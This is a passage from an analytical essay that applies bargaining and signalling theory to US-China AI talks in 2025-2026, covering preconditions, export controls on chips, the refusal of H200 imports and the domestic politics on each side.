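Trager's example is the American ultimatum to Iraq in February 1991. Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait City in 4 days and Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on 2 days and 7 days, which would have forced Iraqi troops to abandon much of their equipment. Iraq was unlikely to accept, so by insisting, the Americans gave up a slower withdrawal they could probably have had. Iraqi leaders could infer from this that the faster timetable mattered a great deal to Washington. *The Scope of Demands*, a later book chapter that develops the same argument, begins with Austria's refusal in 1859 to pull back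 its troops in exchange for Piedmont's demobilisation. The British ambassador heard the refusal in private and concluded that there was "not the smallest hope" of a compromise.

The inference works only if the compromise is worth having, rather than giving all the gains to the other side, and a bigger demand is less likely to succeed. If the chance of total surrender in the example rises to 60%, with a 20% chance that the Target would only compromise, demanding everything is worth 68 to the moderate Signaler and asking for the compromise is worth 52. The moderate Signaler then makes the maximal demand too, so that demand is no longer informative.

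The inference also fails if a state can demand everything and soon settle for less. Trager's Signaler sends a single message, but AI negotiators meet every few months and can revise their demands. A Chinese demand that Washington repeal all its chip rules before any safety talks would be informative only if Beijing gave up something by making it, such as a one-time American offer of a limited licence. The Yuyuan Tantian demand involved no such sacrifice. The same test applies to an American demand that China stop all distillation before the two sides exchange testing methods.

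### A precondition as a threshold

*Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models preconditions directly. In each round of an endless game, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. If the vetoer rejects it, both get nothing for that round. Each player has a private limit, which is the lowest offer worth accepting for the vetoer and the highest offer worth making for the proposer.

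Suppose the vetoer's minimum is 10, 30 or 40 and the proposer's maximum is 20 or 60. A proposer willing to take risks starts with a low offer to learn about the vetoer's minimum. Only a vetoer whose minimum is 10 accepts, and the proposer then offers it 10 in every later round. Had that vetoer refused, a proposer whose maximum is 60 would have raised the offer to 40, so conceding once leads to worse offers.

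The weakest vetoer understands this and wants compensation for revealing that it is weak. In Hwang's formula, the opening offer must equal that vetoer's minimum plus f × d/(1 − d) × 30. Here f is the probability that the proposer can pay 60, d is the weight the vetoer gives to the next round compared with the current one, and 30 is the gap between the lowest and highest minimums. With f at 40% and d at 0.5, the opening offer must be 22. If the vetoer cares more about the future, with d at 0.8, the offer must be 58. But any vetoer would accept 58, so acceptance would no longer identify the weak one, and the tactic fails. Hwang concludes that pressure of this kind rarely succeeds between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other.

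In the game, a precondition is a public threshold that the vetoer sets before the first offer. The vetoer then rejects any offer below it without looking at it. The vetoer can abandon the threshold but can't replace it with a lower one. Hwang compares this to a union leader who says she has no authority to discuss less than $10 an hour. If she comes back the next day with $9, the employer learns that the figure can change and won't believe the next one.

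The threshold works only if the vetoer refuses to look at lower offers. Otherwise, a proposer who can't meet it can keep making a lower offer that would still benefit both sides, and a weak vetoer will eventually want to accept. With the threshold at 60, a proposer who can offer 60 does so in every round and keeps nothing, while a proposer with a limit of 20 never gets a deal. The weakest vetoer gains 50 a round from the first kind of proposer. If 40% of proposers are of that kind, the vetoer gains 20 a round on average, compared with 10 from a threshold of 20 that every proposer can meet. If only 10% can offer 60, the high threshold brings in 5 a round, less than the low one. So a high threshold helps the side that sets it when the other side can probably meet it.

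Conditions are hard to judge because weak and strong vetoers all set the same threshold. A state means its condition, in that it will let talks fail rather than lower it, but it might have been content with far less. Its firmness is therefore poor evidence of its reservation point.

Hwang's historical cases illustrate the model rather than test it, and one of them fits it poorly. Before talks with Israel during the Obama administration, the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, demanded a total freeze on settlements, talks based on the 1967 lines and the release of 104 prisoners. He obtained some of the releases, suspended his United Nations campaign in return, and entered talks that eventually failed. A vetoer following Hwang's strategy would not have accepted only part of what he demanded.

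Talks on AI depart from the model in several ways. Washington and Beijing both make proposals, so each is a proposer on some matters and a vetoer on others. Neither can avoid learning what the other would offer, even by refusing to read a proposal, because they also have contact through embassies, trade delegations and Track Two meetings, where experts and former officials talk unofficially. Officials can also lower a threshold without announcing it, by deciding that a modest step by the other side was what they had meant.

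Hwang also assumes that each player's limit never changes. A government's need for chips or its fear of inspection could change within a year as models improve, so a concession in 2026 is weaker evidence of what it would accept in 2028. In the model, a failed round leaves both players with nothing, whereas a country with the better AI systems may be fairly comfortable without an agreement. These objections weaken the case for the threshold more than the case for the danger of inviting worse offers, because Bessent and He keep meeting and each will remember what the other accepted last time.

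### Why goodwill is harder to show than resolve

A state that sets a precondition is trying to show that it will stay away from talks until the condition is met. It also has to convince the other side that it will talk seriously afterwards, or the other side has no reason to meet the condition. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes up Schelling's observation that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" needs an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. The promise in the Yuyuan Tantian post was also weak, since the post said only that substantive talks "might" follow American proof.

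Yoder gives three reasons why promises like these, and signals of good intentions generally, are harder to believe than threats. The first is that power shifts. A weak but rising state behaves well whether or not it means well, because stronger states could punish it. China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, and American observers couldn't tell whether it would continue once it was stronger. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, because it will be even more willing to fight later.

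AI makes it less clear which country is rising. China is the rising power in Yoder's account, but a country that expects its AI lead to grow raises the same doubt. Beijing could reasonably ask whether an American promise of restraint would last once American systems were good enough to make restraint unnecessary, and Washington could ask the same about a Chinese promise made while China was short of chips.

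Even an honest state has to give something up to show goodwill. A firm state gives up nothing by committing itself to a threat, and the troops it deploys to show resolve are useful if it has to fight, but disarmament leaves even a peaceful state exposed to third parties. An arms control agreement is a convincing sign of goodwill only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. Domestic audiences also do less to make goodwill credible, because they seldom punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival.

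A state's refusal to meet a condition is hard to interpret when meeting it would also put well-meaning states at risk. Suppose half the states in a given position mean well, and that 90% of these, but only 10% of hostile states, would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Agreeing to inspection then raises the probability that a state means well from 50% to 90%. If fear of espionage reduces the share of well-meaning states that would agree to 20%, agreement raises the probability only to 67%. Refusal lowers it only from 50% to 47%, so it is almost no evidence about the state's intentions.

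Yoder's remaining reason is that observers often can't tell which interest lies behind an act. China might want the South China Sea for its resources, national identity, military advantage or control of shipping. The United States cares much more about the last two, so China has an incentive to emphasise the first two. American chip controls raise the same doubt, because a government that wanted to hold back China's whole economy would also claim to be worried only about weapons. When states negotiate over known conflicts, they have more reason to be candid about their priorities. In the 1960s, for example, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

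These are comparisons between theoretical models, with historical examples. Yoder does not claim that reassurance is impossible, and transparency and shared institutions can help under some conditions. But even when two governments would both honour a deal, an analyst should expect more convincing evidence of their resolve than of their goodwill.

### Which acts on AI count as costly signals

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is an early treatment of the question. It sorts signals about AI into four kinds according to when the sender bears the cost. Public commitments to test models tie the sender's hands. Licensing requirements for algorithms and investment in testing facilities incur sunk costs. Sustained verification and tools that track how data centres use their chips incur costs in instalments.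 The sender may later recover what it spends on more interpretable models, because such models are useful anyway.

The classification is a good checklist, but an act can belong to one of the four kinds and still be a poor signal. For example, a testing facility costs money, but a government uninterested in cooperation would still want one for its own purposes. The useful comparison is between what a sincere government would do and what an insincere one would do, as in the Bayesian example. The table applies this comparison to acts from 2025 and 2026.

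| Act | Price for a government that didn't mean it |
|---|---|
| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Substantial: lost sales for an American company |
| China's new controls on rare earth exports, October 2025 | Substantial: lost sales and angry customers |
| China's threat of countermeasures over distillation, September 2026 | Small: a token measure would keep its word |
| Agreement on an incident channel, September 2026 | Very small until somebody has an incident to report |
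| US limits on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Substantial: lost business, and the risk of spoiling a summit three days later |
| Agreement on human control of military decisions, as Bessent described it, November 2026 | Very small: no published text and no monitoring |

The acts that required a large sacrifice all show resolve, while the two acts of goodwill required little. This is the pattern to expect if Yoder's argument is right, but six acts chosen for illustration can't confirm it.

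Both governments also retreated from export controls that hurt their own side. By July 2025 Nvidia was saying that Washington had assured it of H20 licences, and in November 2025 Beijing suspended its October controls for a year. An export control is therefore decent evidence that a government will accept some harm to itself now, but much weaker evidence that it will never trade the control away. Similarly, the American limits of November 2026 make it less likely that Washington would have given up chip controls merely to secure the Shenzhen meeting, but they don't show what it would accept in a larger bargain.

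A state can also misjudge another government's intentions by inferring them from the conduct of its companies. CSET warns that private firms lead much of the work on AI and that their motives may differ from those of their governments. Yuyuan Tantian cited Anthropic's conduct to justify a condition on Washington, and American agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation just before talks with Beijing. The companies' behaviour does not establish what their governments intend in either case. A government that restrained its own company, even at some disadvantage to itself, would give better evidence of its intentions.

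To show goodwill through a sacrifice, Washington might impose on American developers the disclosure rules it wants Chinese developers to follow, and let outsiders check compliance. Beijing might let foreign testers examine a leading Chinese model before release and publish what they find. Either step would delay products and expose secrets, so a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith.

The incident channel offers a smaller test of sincerity. A report through it would be good evidence if it revealed a government's own failure before the rival had noticed, but much weaker evidence if the rival's intelligence services had already found the intrusion.

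## Finding the interest behind a demand

Even a state that is sincere about its condition may care more about the reason behind it than about the condition itself. Beijing, for example, could demand better chips for different reasons. If it resents Washington deciding who may buy them, a fairer procedure might satisfy it. If it wants to train stronger models, it will need the chips or the machines to make them.

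### Principled bargaining

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) describes principled negotiation, a method for getting past stated demands. The book advises negotiators to separate the people from the problem, look for the interests behind positions, invent options before choosing among them, and judge the options by objective criteria.

Separating the people from the problem means judging a demand without letting annoyance with the other side affect the decision. Yuyuan Tantian spent most of its August post attacking an American company, but an American official could still ask whether equal audits made sense.

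To find an interest, a negotiator asks why the other side wants something and why it hasn't accepted what is already on offer. One of Fisher and Ury's examples is the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. In 1978 Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping part, so no border would satisfy both. But Egypt's interest was sovereignty over its own territory, and Israel's was keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. They agreed that Egypt would get the whole peninsula back and leave large areas demilitarised.

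Objective criteria help when the interests really conflict. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, India, speaking for developing countries, wanted mining companies to pay an initial fee of $60 million for each deep-seabed site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. Both changed their positions after looking at an economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. India saw that so large an early payment would make mining nearly impossible, and the United States saw that companies could afford to pay something. A shared test for dangerous AI capabilities might also help governments agree, but only if both sides trusted whoever had built it.

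### A trade across two issues

Suppose Washington and Beijing have two issues to settle. One is how tightly the United States limits chip sales. The other is equal treatment, meaning whether the same safety rules and audits apply to both countries' companies and who writes the rules. Each government divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much each matters to it.

| | Chip limits | Terms of equal treatment |
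|---|---|---|
| Washington | 80 | 20 |
| Beijing | 40 | 60 |

If they split both issues evenly, Washington gets 50 points (40 plus 10) and Beijing also gets 50 (20 plus 30). If Washington instead keeps all its chip limits and Beijing gets all its terms, Washington gets 80 and Beijing 60, so both do better without either changing its mind.

Now suppose Washington has misread Beijing, which really values chips at 80 and the terms at 20. The same trade gives Beijing 20 points, and it refuses, because an even split would have given it 50. American officials might conclude that Beijing had never been serious about equal treatment or about talks, when in fact they had offered it the thing it wanted less. With these values, no trade can leave both sides better off than an even split, because they value the issues identically and their points add up to 100 however they divide them. They could still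 agree on a split, but only by haggling.

Washington can guard against this mistake by adding some chips to its offer. Suppose that having no deal is worth 30 points to each side and that a refusal ends the talks. If Washington adds one eighth of the disputed chips, a Beijing that cares mostly about chips gets 30 points, just enough to accept, and Washington keeps 70. If Washington offers the terms alone, it gets 80 if Beijing accepts and 30 if Beijing refuses. So Washington should leave the chips out only if it is more than 80% sure that Beijing cares more about the terms. It can't settle this by asking, because even a Beijing that cares mostly about the terms has a reason to exaggerate its need for chips, since it would get 65 points from the larger offer instead of 60.

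The main objection to Fisher and Ury is that some conflicts are about relative power. Egypt and Israel wanted different things from the same land, but two states that each want to be the stronger one want the same thing, so asking why they want it won't reveal compatible interests. If Beijing and Washington cared only about the gap between them, every point gained by one would be a loss to the other. Beijing would then see a trade that gave Washington 80 points and Beijing 60 as a 20-point defeat.

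But governments usually care about their own gains as well as the gap, and the weight they give each determines which trades they will accept. Suppose the two sides' points are comparable and Beijing subtracts a fifth of Washington's points from its own. The trade is then worth 44 to Beijing and the even split 40, so it still prefers the trade. If it subtracts half, the trade is worth 20 and the split 25, so it prefers the split. Its preference changes when it subtracts more than a third. The objection is also weaker for some subjects than for others. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would harm both countries without changing the gap between them much, whereas chip controls exist largely to preserve that gap.

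### Three readings of the chip demand

Chinese officials were already objecting to American controls at the Geneva talks in May 2024, where they rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). No known Chinese statement from 2026 makes looser chip controls a condition for attending the AI dialogue, so the demand has remained an issue in the talks without formally blocking them. Analysts disagree about why Beijing keeps making the demand.

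Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up. He puts China about eight months behind and expects it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he pointed out that many weaker chips can together provide a lot of computing power, so China would gain even from chips that American companies no longer consider their best.

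These figures show that China would benefit from more chips, whatever else it wanted. McGuire's more specific evidence is the Geneva meeting, to which he says Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Keaten and Chan's report supports him on the complaints. But the Americans brought complaints too, about China's misuse of AI, and an August 2024 article in Project Syndicate explains that they saw the dialogue as being about threats, not the rest of the relationship. If the Chinese delegation considered the controls a threat, it would have raised them whether its government wanted to overtake the United States or merely to be free of discrimination.

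The main alternative is that Beijing wants equal standing and an end to containment. Yuyuan Tantian's condition concerned equal rules for American companies and did not mention chips. The Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong bases cooperation on reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to poorer countries, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) says the United States still has the advantage in several fields and is unlikely to loosen its hold on key technology. She still recommends working together, which suggests that she does not regard chips as a condition for cooperation.

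Chinese officials prefer this language as well. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should be in "a race of catching up with one another" (quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). Tian (2026) reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that the party's main newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation in June. But a government that only wanted to catch up would also talk about equality, because it sounds better than asking a rival for help. And if "ending containment" means ending the chip controls, the two readings predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour only if Beijing would accept equal rules while the controls stay in place.

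A newer suggestion is that Beijing is afraid of American models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Security evaluations of Mythos alarmed regulators and banks about AI-assisted cyberattacks. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use such models against their networks. It also says the Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned about AI in the hands of hostile forces and the danger to critical infrastructure.

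Fear of Mythos can't have started the chip demand, because Beijing was already complaining about chips in Geneva roughly two years before the model existed. It may have made the demand more urgent, since China would need computing power to build models that find and repair its own security flaws, but there is little direct evidence of this. A May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, mentioned Mythos as an example of how fast AI is advancing everywhere. The essay's concern was losing control of AI, a different fear that Washington could share.

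There is better evidence for that shared fear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi telling a conference in July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo to show that China wants to cooperate, so it contains no quotations that weaken that case. The figures in Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. Beijing could be sincerely worried about AI and still want chips first.

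Since chips would serve all three interests, an analyst learns more from asking what Beijing would take in their place.

| If Beijing mainly wants | It should accept | It should turn down |
|---|---|---|
| To catch up | More chips, even on unequal terms | Equal rules with the chip limits unchanged |
| Equal standing | Jointly written rules, even without more chips | More chips on terms that Washington sets alone |
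| Protection from American models | Early warning and joint testing of hacking abilities | More chips with no restraint on American models |

Washington came close to running one of these tests in 2026, when it offered Chinese companies more chips on terms it had set alone.

### What the H200 chips show

The H200 is an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through there on the way to China faced a 25% tariff.

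By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. In November, Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own supply.

Although Chinese companies ordered few H200s, they wanted chips, and their government was blocking the imports. An anonymous source told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for about $900,000 by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the Reuters story,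 reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not let them in.

It is unclear how many of those 600,000 chips anyone had ordered. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that money had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, which is far too little. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another quarter, or it hadn't yet recorded them, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure were wrong.

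Beijing's refusal has several possible explanations:

- **It doesn't want to depend on an American supplier.** Chinese officials reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run them.
- **It objects to the terms.** Three research assistants make this case in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They say that sending the chips through the United States for testing raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the payment and the tests could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains.
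- **It is holding out for better chips.** Nvidia had asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, and Trump never agreed. A state that took the H200 might expect no better offer, which is the danger in Hwang's model of repeated bargaining. No Chinese official is known to have said this.
- **Its companies can use the chips elsewhere.** James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Companies could then work on the chips remotely.

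The refusal counts against the simplest version of the catch-up reading, in which Beijing takes all the computing power it can get. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips can't yet match, so refusing it has slowed Chinese developers. But a government planning further ahead might accept a delay to avoid building its AI industry on chips that Washington could cut off. Worrying about losing supply was reasonable. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

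The equal-standing reading predicts the refusal more directly, but it doesn't easily explain the exceptions. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, apparently on the same American terms that Beijing was supposed to find humiliating. Fear of hidden access doesn't easily explain them either, because Beijing let in the chips for training, a sensitive use. Beijing seems to have accepted the terms where Chinese chips fell short and refused them elsewhere.

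Secure supply is therefore the most likely interest behind the refusal, and it serves the goals of both catching up and equal standing. If this is right, another batch of H200s would be a poor offer from Washington in exchange for safety commitments. Beijing would probably value chipmaking equipment more, or a promise of supply that a later administration would find hard to break. Washington would also give up more by offering either. In May a committee of the House of Representatives was instead moving towards tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, with a bill to bring allies' rules into line with America's.

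Further evidence could change this judgement. If Washington dropped the testing and the payment and Beijing still kept the chips out, those terms could not have been the main obstacle. If imports rose after the American limits on remote access in November, Chinese companies had probably been relying on chips abroad, though Nvidia's halt would now hide any rise. American negotiators could also make two offers they liked equally well, such as more chips under the existing tests, or the same number of chips with a testing laboratory chosen by both governments. They would learn more about Beijing's interests from its choice than from further statements.

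### How Beijing reads Washington's terms

Washington also has demands with more than one possible motive. It wants the AI dialogue to deal with safety, has kept chips out of it, and wants Chinese developers to stop distilling American models. It has not announced these as preconditions, but they describe the talks it is willing to have.

The American explanation for keeping export controls off the agenda is practical. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favours a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves them out, because the Geneva meeting had stalled. Anyone who remembered that meeting might want to avoid discussing chips simply so that the experts could make progress.

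Many Chinese commentators think the United States plans to make its lead permanent. Export controls deprive China of computing power, and a ban on distillation would remove a cheap way to make up for the shortage. Safety rules would then limit what Chinese developers could do with the chips and models they still had. Each measure has its own justification, but together they would leave China with very few ways to catch up. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, says on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

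A decade of disputes makes the suspicion easier to hold. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai, traces the American campaign to the first Trump administration's restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei. In an article reposted as East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, Chinese experts call American warnings about Chinese AI "old wine in a new bottle". Xi objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials watched Washington cite security to justify blacklists and now fear that it will use safety the same way.

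Chinese military thinking about arms control suggests the same thing. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. Someone with this view will expect a country to propose limits when it is ahead, and American proposals in 2026 fit that expectation. A sincere American proposal would fit it too, so the proposal alone shouldn't make the strategists more confident in their view. McGuire doesn't name the strategists and uses their views to argue for more pressure on China, so an analyst should read the Chinese texts before relying heavily on his summary.

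American officials have supplied much of the evidence for Beijing's reading. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were this far ahead (quoted in Domino Theory). According to the Fudan researchers, he also said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and take them to the world. Former American officials have defended the dialogue partly because it would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese official who read that might well send diplomats instead of engineers to limit what Washington learns.

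The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejects regulation at home for fear of helping China, which makes the terms look even more one-sided. If staying ahead is a good enough reason for Washington to reject limits on its own developers, Beijing can reasonably ask why Chinese developers should accept limits while they are behind.

Washington's approval of H200 sales weakens this reading, because a government interested only in its lead would not have allowed them. One American official defended the sales as a way to strengthen America's own technology industry, which suggests that commercial motives compete with the wish to stay ahead. Beijing also sometimes mistakes a company's view for Washington's. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slowing AI development and keeping the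 chip restrictions. Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook", but a day later Trump called such efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy".

The narrow agenda also limits what Washington can raise. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out open-source policy along with export controls, so China would not have to argue over the freely available models its companies rely on to win users abroad. MacCarthy says China is starting to require its most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users, so at least some safety limits seem to serve Beijing's interests without American pressure.

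Whether a safety rule would preserve the American lead depends on the rule. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind. If both countries had to test every new model for two months before release, the gap would stay at eight months. If both had to freeze development, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both accepted a common ceiling at the level of today's best American model, China could keep going until it reached that level, and the lead would disappear, though chip controls would delay this. An incident channel would not affect the gap. Beijing is therefore right to suspect that a freeze would preserve the American lead, but wrong to suspect the same of a common ceiling, which Washington would have more reason to fear.

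Americans interpret Chinese proposals similarly. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Researchers at Tsinghua University say some in Washington see it as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Both governments may want safer AI, but Beijing may also want more say over the rules, and Washington a lasting lead.

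The demand about distillation offers a way to test Washington's motives. Each government accuses the other's companies of distillation, so Washington could propose a rule that binds developers in both countries, with an agreed definition of distillation and a judge from neither country. Such a rule would serve Washington well if it wants to stop unauthorised copying. If it insisted on banning only Chinese companies from distillation, Beijing would have much better evidence for its reading of the demand than it has now.

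## Reading the domestic politics on both sides

"Washington" and "Beijing" each stand for many people who disagree with one another. In 2026 the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary, members of Congress and the chipmaker Nvidia all influenced what the United States could offer China, and they wanted different things. A negotiator who faces a condition therefore needs to know who in the other country insisted on it and who could block a compromise, including people who never attend the talks.

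### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes negotiation between states as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain over a tentative agreement. At the second, each has to win consent at home, sometimes through a formal vote and sometimes just by keeping agencies and companies from obstructing the deal. A negotiator's win-set is the set of deals these domestic actors would accept. The two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

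In a simplified example, chip access runs from 0, where China can buy no advanced American chips, to 100, where it can buy whatever it likes. The American actors whose consent matters will accept anything up to 40. China needs at least 30 before it will sign a safety agreement, so a deal is possible anywhere from 30 to 40. If Congress then passes a law that caps access at 25, no deal is possible, even though both negotiators still want one.

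A milder law would help the American negotiator. With a cap of 32, the only possible deals lie between 30 and 32, the range Washington likes best. If the two sides split that range evenly, China gets 31 instead of the 35 it would get without the law. A small win-set is therefore an advantage unless it is so small that it no longer overlaps with the other side's. Putnam's example is the Panama Canal treaty talks of the 1970s, when the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the text.

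Negotiators exaggerate their domestic constraints because these can help them win better terms. An American negotiator who could get a large concession through Congress has a reason to say that Congress would accept only a smaller one. If China believes this and needs something in between, it will walk away from a deal that both sides would have accepted. Beijing can check some American claims against votes and bill texts, but Washington has much less evidence to check when a Chinese official says that the leadership would never agree.

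Putnam also distinguishes between a government that breaks an agreement on purpose and one that can't get it approved at home. Because the other side loses either way, it may demand that a negotiator obtain authority at home before the talks begin. This precondition is easy to mistake for hostility.

### Promises made in public

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains how this damage builds up. In his model, each of two leaders can attack, back down or let a crisis continue, and backing down becomes more damaging the longer the crisis lasts. The leader whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to back down. Eventually both have so much to lose by backing down that neither will. Fearon suggests that elected leaders generally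 face stronger domestic audiences, which would make their threats easier to believe than an autocrat's.

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar's *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005) shows that leaders have a reason to make public commitments before talks even if each already knows what the other wants. Suppose two leaders would normally split 100 points evenly. Before the talks, each can promise the public 60 points, and would then lose half a point at home for every point short of 60.

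| | B promises nothing | B promises 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A promises nothing** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A promises 60** | A 60, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

Suppose two leaders are dividing 100 points, and each can promise people at home to win 60. If only one promises, that leader gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both promise, they split the points evenly, but each loses 5 at home for falling 10 short. Each leader does better by promising, whatever the other does, so both promise and end up with 45 instead of the 50 each would get if neither promised. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for governments to negotiate in secret.

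A heavier penalty leads to deadlock. If a leader loses 6 points at home for each missing point, neither can accept less than about 51.4, and there aren't enough points for both. Both leave with nothing, assuming the public punishes a bad deal more than no deal. *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, a 2009 article by the same two researchers, finds that war becomes possible when both sides use public commitments as leverage.

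### Whether the public punishes an empty threat

Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. Michael Tomz tested the assumption in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults. He randomly assigned them one of two stories about a country that invades its neighbour. In one, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to push the invaders out by force and then does nothing. Disapproval of the president was 33% when he had said the United States would stay out and 49% when he had made the empty threat.

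Some of that difference may have little to do with backing down. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger point out that some people dislike the threat itself, so experiments like Tomz's can overstate how much the public cares about consistency.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that the domestic penalty for backing down, which is supposed to make a democratic leader's threats believable, matters much in real crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they look at crises since 1945 and find that leaders usually avoid clear commitments because they want to keep their options open. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement, and foreign autocrats seem not to notice the penalty.

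A leader who dropped a precondition on AI would probably lose less than the 16 points. Voters can easily understand and resent a president abandoning a country to invaders, as Tomz's did, but most would never have heard of a demand about model audits that a president quietly dropped. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails but announced safety rules with Xi two months later, and there is no sign that his supporters punished him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll on the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These voters might object to a bad AI policy, but Trump's remark about guardrails doesn't look like a promise he would have to keep.

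Autocrats may face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that the penalty depends on whether people at home can coordinate to remove the leader, and whether foreigners can see that they can. Senior members of a ruling party often can, and she finds that most autocracies signal resolve about as well as democracies. Personal dictatorships do worse, since everyone who might remove the leader depends on him. China has a ruling party, but it abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018 and Xi dominates the leadership, so it is debatable whether it now belongs with the party regimes or the personal dictatorships.

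Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the public can still matter in China. The government allowed anti-American protests after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Allowing protests is risky because the protesters may turn on the government if it then makes concessions. Weiss therefore reads allowing them as a sign of resolve and preventing them as a sign that Beijing wants to settle.

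Weiss and Allan Dafoe later ran survey experiments in China on territorial disputes, published as *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk even if nothing followed, so the wording of a threat deserves attention. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "measures" over distillation in September, and the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" over chips in November. Both statements could have won approval at home without obliging Beijing to do much.

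### Congress and the defence bill

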